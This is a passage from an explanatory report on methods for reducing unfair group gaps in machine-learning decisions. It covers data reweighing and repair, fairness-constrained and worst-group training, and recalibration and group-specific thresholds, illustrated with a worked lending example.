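Another family of repairs changes the features so that they reveal less about a person's group. A well-known version is the disparate impact remover, which Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. It adjusts each numerical feature separately, ranking people within their own group and giving people of equal rank the same new value, somewhere between the two original values. If the median income is $60,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B, the person in the middle of each group might get a repaired income of $50,000. The order of people within each group stays the same, but income alone no longer indicates their group.

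New applicants need the same treatment, so the lender must know their group at decision time to rank them within it. Reweighing uses the group only during training, so the lender can make decisions without it.

Zemel and colleagues proposed learned representations in 2013. Their method replaces each person's features with a set of probabilities of belonging to various typical profiles, or prototypes. An algorithm chooses the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

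- the difference between the groups in how often people fall under each prototype
- the information lost when the prototypes replace the original features
- the error in predicting the target from the prototypes.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) say in *How to be fair?* that the method behaves more like in-processing because it trains a predictor along the way.

The main drawback of altering features is the loss of useful information. Sohn and colleagues show that a model's predictions can never depend on the group more strongly than the features do. Removing all group information from the features is therefore enough to ensure demographic parity, but a particular prediction task may not require removing that much. Their task-tailored method alters the data only as much as needed to weaken the link between the group and the predictions. In a toy regression problem, it balanced accuracy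 and fairness better than two methods that remove group information regardless of the task, and this held for three types of model.

Deciding which information is illegitimate is also hard. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a postcode in a loan application. The postcode correlates with race, but it may also show that an applicant lives in a town whose only large factory is about to close. Blocking the postcode loses the warning about the factory. Zheng and colleagues add an estimated variable to stand for local economic conditions and require it to be independent of race. This keeps some of the useful signal, but someone still has to decide in advance which influences on the outcome are acceptable.

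### Whether records are wrong or missing

The right repair depends on how the data became biased. Favier and colleagues compare two possible causes, label bias and selection bias. In label bias, the data include the right people but record some of their outcomes incorrectly, and the chance of an error depends on a person's group. For example, the health-care algorithm used cost to represent illness. In selection bias, the recorded outcomes are correct but some people are missing, and the chance of being missing depends on both group and outcome.

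Favier and colleagues suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have involved selection bias. The tax authority's system for choosing whom to check for fraud disproportionately affected people who weren't Dutch nationals. Much of its data came from tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence.

An invented example shows why the cause matters. Suppose groups A and B each have 200 borrowers. In each group, 100 people are in the High band, of whom 90 repay, and 100 are in the Low band, of whom 10 repay. Then, for half of group B's repaid loans in each band, either the lender loses the records (selection bias) or staff record the loans as defaults (label bias). The table gives the High-band repayment rate that a model would learn if it used group membership as an input.

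| Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 90% | 90% |
| Selection bias | 90% | 81.8% |
| Selection bias, after reweighing | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Label bias | 90% | 45% |
| Label bias, after reweighing | 84.4% | 59.6% |
| Label bias, after relabelling | 75% | 70% |

Reweighing suits selection bias. Losing half of the repaid loans from the records halves the odds of repayment in every band, from 9 to 4.5 in the High band and from 1/9 to 1/18 in the Low band. Reweighing can reverse this because it multiplies a group's odds by the same number in every band. The High band's repayment rate comes out at 87.1% rather than 90% because reweighing preserves the overall repayment rate in the surviving records, which is too low.

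Label bias lowers the odds in the High band from 9 to 0.8, a much larger drop than in the Low band, so no single multiplier can reverse both changes. Relabelling comes closer to treating the groups alike because it concentrates on group B's High band, where most of the false defaults are. But it also marks 25 genuine repayments in group A as defaults and leaves both groups well below the true rate.

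The cause also determines whether enforcing demographic parity on the model's decisions helps. The correct policy in this example is to approve the High band, which is half of each group. Label bias leaves the bands unchanged, so the correct policy still has equal approval rates on the faulty records, and enforcing parity pushes a model towards it. Under selection bias, only 55 of group B's 150 surviving records are in the High band, so on these records the correct policy approves 50% of group A and 37% of group B. A lender that closed this apparent gap would favour group B among real applicants. Favier and colleagues prove that this problem arises generally when selection bias works against one group but not the other.

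One way to avoid this problem is to measure the gap on people whom the selection has not affected. Favier and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which several corrected models became less accurate as selection bias increased. The exception was a model whose gap was measured on an unbiased sample, which didn't need to include people's outcomes. A lender may already have such a sample, since it has a file on every applicant.

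The data sometimes contain clues about the cause. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, men with a master's degree have a favourable outcome 75% of the time and women 50%. With a doctorate, the figures are 100% and 67%. Women's rate is two-thirds of men's at both levels. Label bias would produce this pattern if equally qualified men and women deserved equal outcomes and a third of women's favourable outcomes had been changed to unfavourable ones. Selection bias would multiply the odds by a constant, which doesn't fit these figures. Real data are rarely this clear, and Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their tests require exact knowledge of the probabilities.

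Their theory also assumes that missing records depend only on a person's group and outcome. That assumption fails when a lender has outcomes only for approved applicants, because approval depends on the score. Reweighing can't help with the Mid band if there are no Mid outcomes to reweigh.

Experiments give mixed support for matching the repair to the cause. When Favier and colleagues tested reweighing on synthetic data with selection bias, it performed worse than their theory predicted. They suspect that the models they used, random forests, which combine many decision trees, respond weakly to weights. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) also used random forests, on 11 real datasets, and found that overall, standard reweighing gave no significantly better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than weighting all records equally. These results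 are good reasons to test reweighing on the actual model, but they don't refute the distinction between the two causes.

### Whether the repair reaches the decisions

Critics of pre-processing object that a repaired dataset guarantees nothing about a model's decisions. The lending table supports them. Suppose the lender trains a group-blind model on the reweighed records, which are perfectly balanced, with the score band as its only feature. The model learns repayment rates of 89%, 50% and 11% for the three bands, compared with 90%, 50% and 10% before reweighing. With the threshold at 75%, it approves the same 60 people as before, so the selection rates are still 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

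A different threshold can produce the opposite problem. If the model can use group membership and the lender approves everyone at 50% or above, group B's Mid applicants qualify but group A's don't. The selection rates become 40% in group A and 60% in group B.

Kamiran and Calders claim only that a model trained on repaired data is "likely" to discriminate less, and they found a larger effect for algorithms that are sensitive to small changes in the data. The guarantee Zheng and colleagues use applies only to a "reasonable" model, meaning one that closely matches its training data. Sohn and colleagues go further and work out conditions under which other people's models will also be fairer and remain accurate. They say no earlier task-tailored method had such a result.

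A smaller gap between groups' acceptance rates may not be an improvement. Saini and colleagues give an example with six people, two in group A and four in group B. Before reweighing, the model accepts nobody in group A and three people in group B. Afterwards, it still accepts nobody in group A and only one person in group B. The gap falls from 75 to 25 percentage points and accuracy stays at 67%, but a qualified person in group B is now rejected and nobody new is accepted.

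Some newer methods choose weights by their effect on a trained model. Saini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and modifies the most successful sets of weights. Its weights gave significantly better trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity than both standard reweighing and equal weights on 10 of the 11 datasets. When the researchers replaced demographic parity with a measure of missed positive cases, the weights did significantly better than both on two datasets. Each run trained the model 1,000 times.

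*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs less computation. It trains a model once, estimates how each record affects the model's errors in each group, reduces the weight of records that favour one group over the other, and retrains the model. Across seven datasets and four fairness measures, the gaps shrank by about 50% on average. But weights designed for one model may not suit another, so both methods lose part of pre-processing's appeal to a data owner.

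Pre-processing did shrink the gaps in Kamiran and Calders's experiments, but the objection shows that an organisation has to test the model's decisions as well as the repaired data. The test data should be unaltered, as they were in those experiments. If the labels are biased, the test labels are wrong too, so the organisation also needs a sample of cases whose outcomes someone has checked independently. Data owners can't test every model that others will build, but they can try several common types before releasing the data. Testing also has to continue once a model is in use, because the correction made by reweighting the data in Amsterdam's welfare pilot didn't hold.

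### Use in software projects

Most evidence about practice comes from public code. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 GitHub projects that used one of 13 fairness libraries. About 70% were tutorials or experiments. The other 60 addressed practical tasks such as credit approval and predicting the length of hospital stays.

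Among the corrections in these 60 projects, 44.8% were in-processing, 37.9% were pre-processing and 17.2% were post-processing. Research publications follow the same order. Pre-processing was the most common type until in-processing overtook it. Resampling and reweighing together made up 20.7% of all corrections, and methods that transform the data made up 17.2%. These account for all the pre-processing corrections, so none used relabelling. The figures come from a small number of public projects, and companies may do something different in private.

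One project applied reweighing to data on police use of force, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, and then recalculated a fairness measure on the reweighed dataset. Reweighing makes the gap between groups in the dataset zero by design, so this check could not have shown whether the model's predictions had improved.

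## Changing how the model is trained

Repairing a dataset can leave a model's decisions unchanged because ordinary training doesn't measure the gap between groups. It only looks for the model with the smallest loss, a number that measures how far the predictions miss the target. In-processing changes the training to reduce both the loss and a measure of unfairness between groups, so somebody at the organisation has to specify how much accuracy it will give up for how much equality.

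The approach also suits a lender that cannot ask new applicants about their race, because the algorithm needs to know people's groups only during training and the finished model can work without that information. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, count this as an advantage over setting a separate threshold for each group.

### Adding a penalty

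The simplest method adds a penalty to what the algorithm minimises:

average loss + *λ* × gap between groups.

The organisation chooses *λ*. At zero, training is ordinary, and a larger *λ* makes the algorithm accept more loss to narrow the gap.

Two rules for the lending table each make 52 errors in 200 decisions. "Approve High" rejects 46 people who would repay and accepts 6 who would default, while "Approve High and Mid" rejects 6 who would repay and accepts 46 who would default. The gap in true positive rates is 19.2 points under the first rule and 6.1 under the second. An algorithm that only minimizes errors scores the two rules equally, so adding even a tiny penalty on the gap makes it choose the second.

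The first rule makes a profit of 36 units and the second loses 44, so switching to the second reduces profit by 80 units and narrows the gap by 0.131. Training therefore selects the second rule only if the penalty exceeds 80/0.131, or about 609 units per unit of gap (roughly 6 units per percentage point).

A third rule would become the best choice long before that. Approving nobody earns nothing, but it also has no gap, because the true positive rate is zero in both groups. It beats "approve High" once *λ* exceeds 36/0.192, or about 187. A lender that trained for profit with a heavy penalty would end up with a model that rejects everyone. This is an extreme case of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. A penalty on the gap alone doesn't prevent this, so the lender would also need a requirement such as a minimum true positive rate in each group.

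The gap is also difficult for many training algorithms to reduce directly, because they need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A slight change to the parameters usually changes no yes-or-no decision, so the gap stays flat and then jumps. Designers often penalise a smooth substitute instead, such as the correlation between scores and group membership. Agarwal and colleagues object that these substitutes are weaker than the fairness definitions they replace, and that the resulting methods tend to work with only one family of models.

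Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use a correlation penalty when nobody has recorded the protected attribute. They estimate each person's probability of belonging to each hidden group from features that seem related to that attribute. They then remove the part of every feature that those probabilities predict, and train a penalised logistic regression on the remainder. In their tests on standard datasets, group gaps fell substantially, with a modest loss of accuracy. But the hidden groups are statistical clusters, and an organisation with no group records at all can't check that they correspond to race or sex.

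### Constraints and repeated training

An organisation may find it easier to name a limit ("a gap of at most five points") than a value of *λ*. Agarwal and colleagues turn such limits into a game between two algorithms. It uses the expression

*L*(*Q*, *λ*) = err(*Q*) + Σ *λₖ* (gap*ₖ*(*Q*) − limit*ₖ*),

where *Q* is a mix of models, err(*Q*) is its error rate, and each limit has its own multiplier *λₖ*, which can't be negative. A learner chooses models to make *L* small, and an opponent chooses multipliers to make it large. If a gap exceeds its limit, the opponent can increase *L* by raising that multiplier, and the learner then has to narrow the gap. The procedure runs as follows:

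1. Start with equal multipliers.
2. Convert the multipliers into a cost for approving and a cost for rejecting each person in the training data.
3. Train a model that minimises the total cost. Any algorithm that accepts weighted records can do this.
4. Measure the model's gaps. Raise the multipliers of the limits it breaks and lower the others.
5. Repeat until neither side could gain more than a small tolerance by changing its average choice. The result is a mix of the models trained along the way.

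The lending table illustrates how the method adjusts costs. A wrong decision has a cost of 1. Suppose the net multipliers for equalising true positive rates are 0.05 for group A and −0.05 for group B. The method divides each multiplier by the share of all applicants who belong to that group and would repay, which is 0.29 for A and 0.21 for B. This adds 0.172 to the cost of approving an applicant in group A who would repay, and subtracts 0.238 from the cost of approving one in group B.

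Rejecting all 80 people in the Mid band costs 40, one for each repayer turned away. Approving them all costs 40 for the defaulters, plus 3.4 in surcharges and minus 4.8 in discounts, for a total of 38.7. The learner therefore approves the Mid band, and applying that rule doesn't require knowing anyone's group.

The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It can't enforce calibration or predictive parity, because those compare people grouped by the model's own scores or decisions, and the method requires the comparison groups to be fixed before the model exists. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, notes that in the AIF360 toolkit's version, the difference between two groups can reach twice the bound the user enters. A lender that wants a gap of at most five percentage points would therefore need to enter 0.025.

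Because the result is a mix of models, the system picks one at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different answers. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of multipliers and keeping the single model with the best trade-off. With two groups and demographic parity, the search covers one number. With four groups it covers three, or six for equalised odds, which they consider too much computation.

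Experiments compared constrained training with two alternatives on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Reweighing the data often left a substantial gap. Group-specific adjustment of the finished model's outputs removed the gap but sometimes caused more errors. Constrained training matched or beat both, within statistical uncertainty. Cruz and Hardt later tested this result on a much larger scale. To make the comparison fair to output adjustment, the experiments gave every method the protected attribute at decision time. They therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of a group-blind model, although the ability to train such a model was one of the main reasons for choosing constrained training.

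*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that for every limit on the gap there is a penalty with the same best result, so the two methods aim at the same models. Its theory also suggests that group-blind models can still take group into account indirectly. When the best model can't use a person's group, it adjusts the threshold according to how likely each combination of group and outcome is, given the person's other features. It would treat a woman whose file resembles most men's files much as it treats a man.

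### Training against an adversary

Another way to remove the influence of group membership is to train a second model to detect it. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) pairs a predictor with an adversary, which is trained to predict each person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the output carries no information about the group, which is demographic parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the predictor's output helps it only if that output contains information about the group that the outcome doesn't.

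Let *g* be the direction in which changing the predictor's parameters most increases its own loss, and *h* the same for the adversary's loss. Ordinary training moves against *g*. Zhang and colleagues move against

*g* − proj*ₕ* *g* − *αh*.

The middle term removes the part of *g* that lies along *h*, so that improving the predictions can't also help the adversary. The last term pushes the predictor towards outputs that make the adversary's task harder, and *α* sets the strength of this term.

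A predictor trained with this method can still use group membership. In a toy example, the unfair model gave group membership a positive weight, while the corrected model gave it a negative weight to cancel the information about group in another feature. The group column can be removed, but the predictor must then compensate in some other way.

In predicting high incomes from the Adult census data, the method nearly achieved equalised odds and lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

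| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap between men's and women's true positive rates closed, almost entirely because the men's rate fell. Among people in the test set who had high incomes, the corrected model identified two more women and 222 fewer men than the uncorrected model. If a lender used such predictions to approve loans, the correction would help very few creditworthy women. The small drop in overall accuracy does not show this, so an organisation should compare each group's rates before and after a correction, as well as the gap between groups.

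### Training for the worst-performing group

The methods so far address a gap in decisions. A misleading feature needs a different method, one meant to stop the model relying on a pattern that fails for some people. Researchers found, for instance, that networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with the loss of whichever group fares worst:

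choose the model that minimises max*₉* (average loss in group *g*).

A group here is a combination of the outcome and the misleading feature. The Waterbirds dataset contains 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and only 56 on land, so a model can achieve high average accuracy by relying on the background. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and adjusts the model in proportion to those weights.

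At first this barely worked, because a large neural network can memorise all its training images, including the 56 awkward ones. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so there is no worst group to concentrate on. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with either form of training.

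Sagawa and colleagues then stopped the networks from memorising, either by penalising large parameters far more heavily than usual or by ending training early. With further tuning, accuracy on the worst group reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 47.8%. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 points on CelebA. Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight did nearly as well on these images, but on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

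The method protects only the groups that somebody has defined. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) divided the same data in different ways. Some divisions improved fairness, while others lowered the worst group's accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. A group's make-up can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within a minority group in Waterbirds, and most existing methods became notably less accurate on their worst group.

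It is also the wrong tool when none of the features is misleading. Suppose the lender applied it to the lending table, measuring accuracy in four groups (A and B, each split into those who repaid and those who defaulted). The best group-blind rule would approve the High band and a random half of the Mid band, which would raise the lowest group accuracy from 42.9% to 66.7%. But it would also turn the profit of 36 units into a loss of 4.

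### Refitting only the last layer

Retraining only the last layer of a neural network may be enough. The earlier layers turn an image or text into a list of internal features, and the last layer weights these features to make a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) suspected that ordinary training finds the right features but weights them badly.

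They tested this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained in the ordinary way had 73.8% accuracy on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones, so it had learned to recognise the birds. The correction is therefore to keep the early layers as they are, discard the last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset in which every group is the same size.

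| Accuracy on the worst group | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Refitting did about as well as worst-group training on three of the four benchmarks, and it needed group labels only for the small dataset. Once the internal features had been computed, it took minutes on a single graphics processor even with 1.2 million images. However, refitting lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

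The last layer can only use what the earlier layers supply. Image networks tend to judge objects by texture more than by shape. On images where texture and shape conflicted, refitting the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on images without reliable texture reached 81.4%.

Later work indicates that most of the benefit of refitting comes from balancing the data, as in pre-processing. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the original dataset and the small one used for refitting, while keeping their sizes fixed. Refitting generally helped only when the small dataset was better balanced than the original, although some researchers had earlier reported gains when the two were equally unbalanced. Its results closely resembled those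 of ordinary training on equally balanced data, but with refitting an organisation has to label and balance only a small sample.

Even that may be hard when the minority is tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cut several image datasets to 1,000 examples, with 1% in the smallest group. That left 8 images from this group for training and 2 for validation, the stage at which researchers compare settings. A balanced dataset drawn from the training images could contain only 8 from each group. Delzer and Bender conclude that the need for group labels hinders many methods in practice, and that software for finding the groups automatically works poorly with such imbalance. The method that performed most consistently in their study does not use group labels. It generates altered copies of images in which only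 the misleading feature has changed, and a person or a trusted model labels them.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images and text, but most decisions about loans or benefits use data in tables. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) applies robust training to large pretrained models for tables. It tests them on US income data against 30 other methods, without using true group labels for training or for choosing settings.

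### Searching among nearly equal models

An organisation can also leave the training objective alone and train many models. They might use different features, settings or random starting points. The organisation discards those that perform clearly worse than the best one and keeps the model with the smallest gap among the rest:

minimise gap(*f*), subject to performance(*f*) ≥ best performance − *ε*.

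The investigators in the Upstart case did this with different subsets of features. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the principle as a search for the "less discriminatory alternative", which has a role in US disparate-impact law. If two models serve the organisation equally well, it should use the one that disadvantages a group less. Unlike a penalty, this search does not seem to make the model less useful to the organisation.

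Whether it requires none depends on how the organisation measures performance. If a lender counts errors, "approve High and Mid" does as well as "approve High" and has a much smaller gap in true positive rates, so the lender would have to adopt it. If the lender measures profit, "approve High and Mid" is 80 units worse and would drop out of the search. The choice of fairness measure also matters. The gap in approval rates is 20 points under both rules (40% and 20% under "approve High", 80% and 60% under "approve High and Mid"), but group B's rate rises from half of group A's to three-quarters. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite an argument by Laufer and others that finding such alternatives takes qualitative judgement as well as metrics, and the lending table supports this.

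The available information also limits what a search can find. With the score band as the only feature, no group-blind rule that makes 52 errors has a gap in true positive rates below 6.1 points. Closing the gap completely requires at least 67 errors and a rule that approves the whole Mid band and rejects about a third of the High band at random, which few lenders would want to defend. Better features might improve these figures, but training thousands more models on the same feature wouldn't. In the hospital data that Watson-Daniels and colleagues examined, varying the model while keeping its target changed few selections, so a search there would have had few meaningfully different models to choose from.

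Chance also affects the measured gap. The lending table has so few creditworthy applicants that the 19.2-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points. A lender that compares hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap will partly be selecting for chance, and the gap is likely to widen among new applicants. The lender should set aside some cases before the search and use them only to check the chosen model. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of models and settings was unreliable when the smallest group had only 2 validation images, because a model's measured accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

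### Computing cost, instability and access

According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, the usual complaints about in-processing are that it can require a lot of computing, depends on the type of model and is harder to fit into an existing system. The amount of computing varies by method and model. In Agarwal and colleagues' method, the maximum number of training runs grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can quadruple the work. That hardly matters for a logistic regression on loan files, which trains quickly, but it could rule the method out for a large neural network. A single run of worst-group training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. The extra computing comes mainly from repeating the training to find good settings, and refitting the last layer avoids most of that.

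Instability is a more serious problem for adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly make the training diverge. Their first attempts often ended closer to demographic parity than to the equalised odds they wanted, and they had to increase *α* gradually while reducing the step size. Their proof that the method works assumes that training converges and that the loss functions have a particular shape. They acknowledge that neural networks mostly don't meet the second condition.

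Other methods can reduce instability. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds was 2.4 points with ordinary training and 0.2 after Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer. On CelebA it fell from 2.8 to 1.1, but on the two text benchmarks refitting made the results slightly more variable. An organisation can measure instability by repeating the whole correction several times and comparing the gaps and the people selected.

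The need for access is harder to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues treat the training algorithm as a black box, but somebody has to run it repeatedly on records that include outcomes and groups. Refitting the last layer requires the network's internal features. An organisation without such access, like Barcelona Activa, could ask the vendor to train within a stated limit on the gap and to report each group's rates. It would have to repeat the request whenever the vendor retrained the model.

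## Adjusting scores and decisions after training

An organisation that can't retrain its model, or persuade a vendor to do so, can still change how it uses the scores. This post-processing needs very little information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) derives a correction for a yes-or-no model and two groups using only the share of people in each of the eight combinations of group, outcome and prediction.

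Post-processing is also quick, and the same software works with any model that produces scores, while methods that alter training often need a separate version for each type of model (Cruz and Hardt, 2023, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*). In Cruz and Hardt's tests, Agarwal and colleagues' method, which trains the model repeatedly, took about ten times as long as training the underlying model once. Researchers disagree about whether adjusted outputs are as good as those of a retrained model.

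### Recalibrating scores and moving the threshold

Recalibration is for scores that are systematically too high or too low. Analysts take past cases that the model didn't train on, compare the scores with the outcomes, and fit a function that converts each old score into a new one. The logistic method, also known as Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula as

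new score = 1 / (1 + exp(*As* + *B*)),

where *s* is the old score and the analysts choose *A* and *B* to fit the outcomes. Analysts often use the logarithm of the odds for *s*.

Suppose a lender's model is overconfident and the best fit is *A* = −0.5 and *B* = 0. This replaces the odds of repayment with their square root. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A score of 80% becomes 67%. The lender's threshold is 75%, so before recalibration it approved people with a score of 80% and lost a third of a unit on each, on average. After recalibration it refuses them at the same threshold.

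Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of repayment never falls as the old score rises. Suppose four equal-sized groups of past borrowers, ordered from lowest to highest score, repaid at rates of 20%, 50%, 40% and 90%. The third group repaid less often than the second, so the method merges the two and gives both 45%. Assuming so little helps when the errors don't follow an S-shaped curve, but *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that isotonic regression tends to overfit when it has few cases to learn from.

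No single recalibration method performs best in every experiment. On a dataset about customers leaving a telephone company, *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found isotonic regression best for four of five models, while the logistic method made scores slightly worse when they were already well calibrated. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth functions did better than methods that sort scores into bins. It also recommends checking whether recalibration has made the model worse at distinguishing between cases, which a measure of calibration alone can miss.

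Recalibration needs outcomes from across the range of scores, so a lender that has only approved the High band can't use it on the Mid band. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) adds that the cases must be fresh and representative, and that a calibrated model can still be frequently wrong or unfair. Recalibrating with a single increasing function keeps people in the same order, so it can't change who is in the top 3% for a care-management programme, except by creating ties.

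Once the scores are right, the best threshold is *c*/(*c* + *g*), where *g* is the gain from a repaid loan and *c* is the loss from a default. The lender's threshold would fall from 75% to 67% if it recovered enough from defaulters to lose only 2 units on each. A lender can make this change in minutes, without knowing anyone's group.

However, a single threshold is a crude way to close a gap between groups, because lowering it enough to admit the Mid band would turn the lender's profit into a loss.

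### Calibration in overlapping subgroups

Scores can be calibrated for a whole group and still be badly wrong for people within it. Suppose the lender's model gave everyone in group B the group's average repayment rate, 42%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with the threshold at 75%, nobody in group B would get a loan, not even the 18 people in the High band who would repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how this could happen without malice. An algorithm that maximises a lender's returns may concentrate on learning about groups with more good borrowers and assign everyone else a fixed low score.

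Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup on a long list. The subgroups can overlap, and the list can include any large enough subgroup that a simple rule can pick out from the files, such as women under 30 with a mortgage. In outline, the correction works as follows:

1. Choose the subgroups and a tolerance.
2. Within each subgroup, take people with similar scores and compare their average score with how often the outcome occurred.
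3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance, because a shift for one subgroup can upset another.

In the example, people in group B's High band score 42% but repay 90% of the time, so their scores rise by 48 points. The other 80 people in group B still score 42%, but 24 of them (30%) would repay, so their scores fall by 12 points. If the Mid band is also on the list, the next rounds move its scores to 50% and the Low band's to 10%.

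A shift of size *d* for a share *w* of all applicants reduces the mean squared error of the scores by *wd*². The error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, and the final scores are at least as accurate as the originals by this measure. The guarantee assumes the analysts have enough data to estimate each subgroup's true rate.

Multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a forecaster who, on each of ten days, predicts an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city could complain that the forecaster gave its dry days an 80% chance of rain and the other city's dry days only 20%. But nobody could have told the dry days from the wet ones in advance, so the complaint doesn't reveal a fault in the forecasts.

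Many models may not need the correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives theoretical reasons to expect that ordinary training often produces multicalibrated scores. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this by running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, with 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups in each dataset. For simple neural networks on data in tables, the algorithms didn't improve calibration in the worst subgroup. They helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large image and language models. Logistic or isotonic recalibration was sometimes nearly as good and took far less computation.

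The algorithms also need a lot of data. For the original method, Hansen and colleagues give a typical sample size that grows with the fourth power of 1/tolerance, so halving the tolerance requires 16 times as many cases. Cases used for the correction are unavailable for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that on some benchmarks, isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a dedicated correction.

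Meta has had better results. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires a list of features rather than subgroups. It trains decision trees to predict the outcome from those features and the model's current score, uses them to correct the score, and repeats this until the corrections stop helping on held-out cases. In live tests, it outperformed logistic recalibration on 24 of 27 models. On 11 public datasets, it reduced a measure of the worst subgroup's miscalibration by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression.

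Nearly all of these researchers work for Meta, and the live tests measured prediction quality, not the treatment of protected groups. The public tests also started from logistic regression, a simple model that probably left more errors to correct than Hansen and colleagues' neural networks did. Before buying or building anything, an organisation can cheaply find out which of these cases its own model resembles by checking its scores in the subgroups it cares about.

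### A separate threshold for each group

The scores in the lending table are already calibrated in every band, yet creditworthy people in group B are less likely to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues would close this gap by giving each group its own threshold. If scores aren't yet calibrated, recalibrating them first may help, since *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that adjusting calibrated scores led to fairer decisions than adjusting uncalibrated ones.

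Choosing the thresholds is easier with a graph. Each possible threshold for a group is a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, and the line through these points is the group's ROC curve. Approving only the High band puts group A at (9.5%, 62.1%) and group B at (3.4%, 42.9%). Adding the Mid band moves them to (57.1%, 96.6%) and (37.9%, 90.5%). The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two neighbouring points by approving a random share of the applicants in a band.

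Equal opportunity requires the two groups to be at the same height on the graph, which the lender can achieve by raising group B to 62.1%. That means approving about 26 of group B's 42 creditworthy applicants, 18 of whom already have loans. Since half of Mid applicants repay, the lender has to approve 16 more people, about 40% of group B's Mid band, to reach the other eight. This costs 16.1 units and raises group B's false positive rate to 17.4%.

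The lender can instead lower group A's rate to 42.9% by refusing about 31% of the group's High band. That means 12 fewer loans, 11 of which would have been repaid. This costs 7.4 units, and nobody in group B gains. An optimiser that maximises profit, constrained only to equalise the rates, will therefore lower group A's rate. Mixing the two approaches wouldn't be cheaper, because closing each percentage point of the gap costs 0.39 units by lowering group A's rate and 0.84 by raising group B's.

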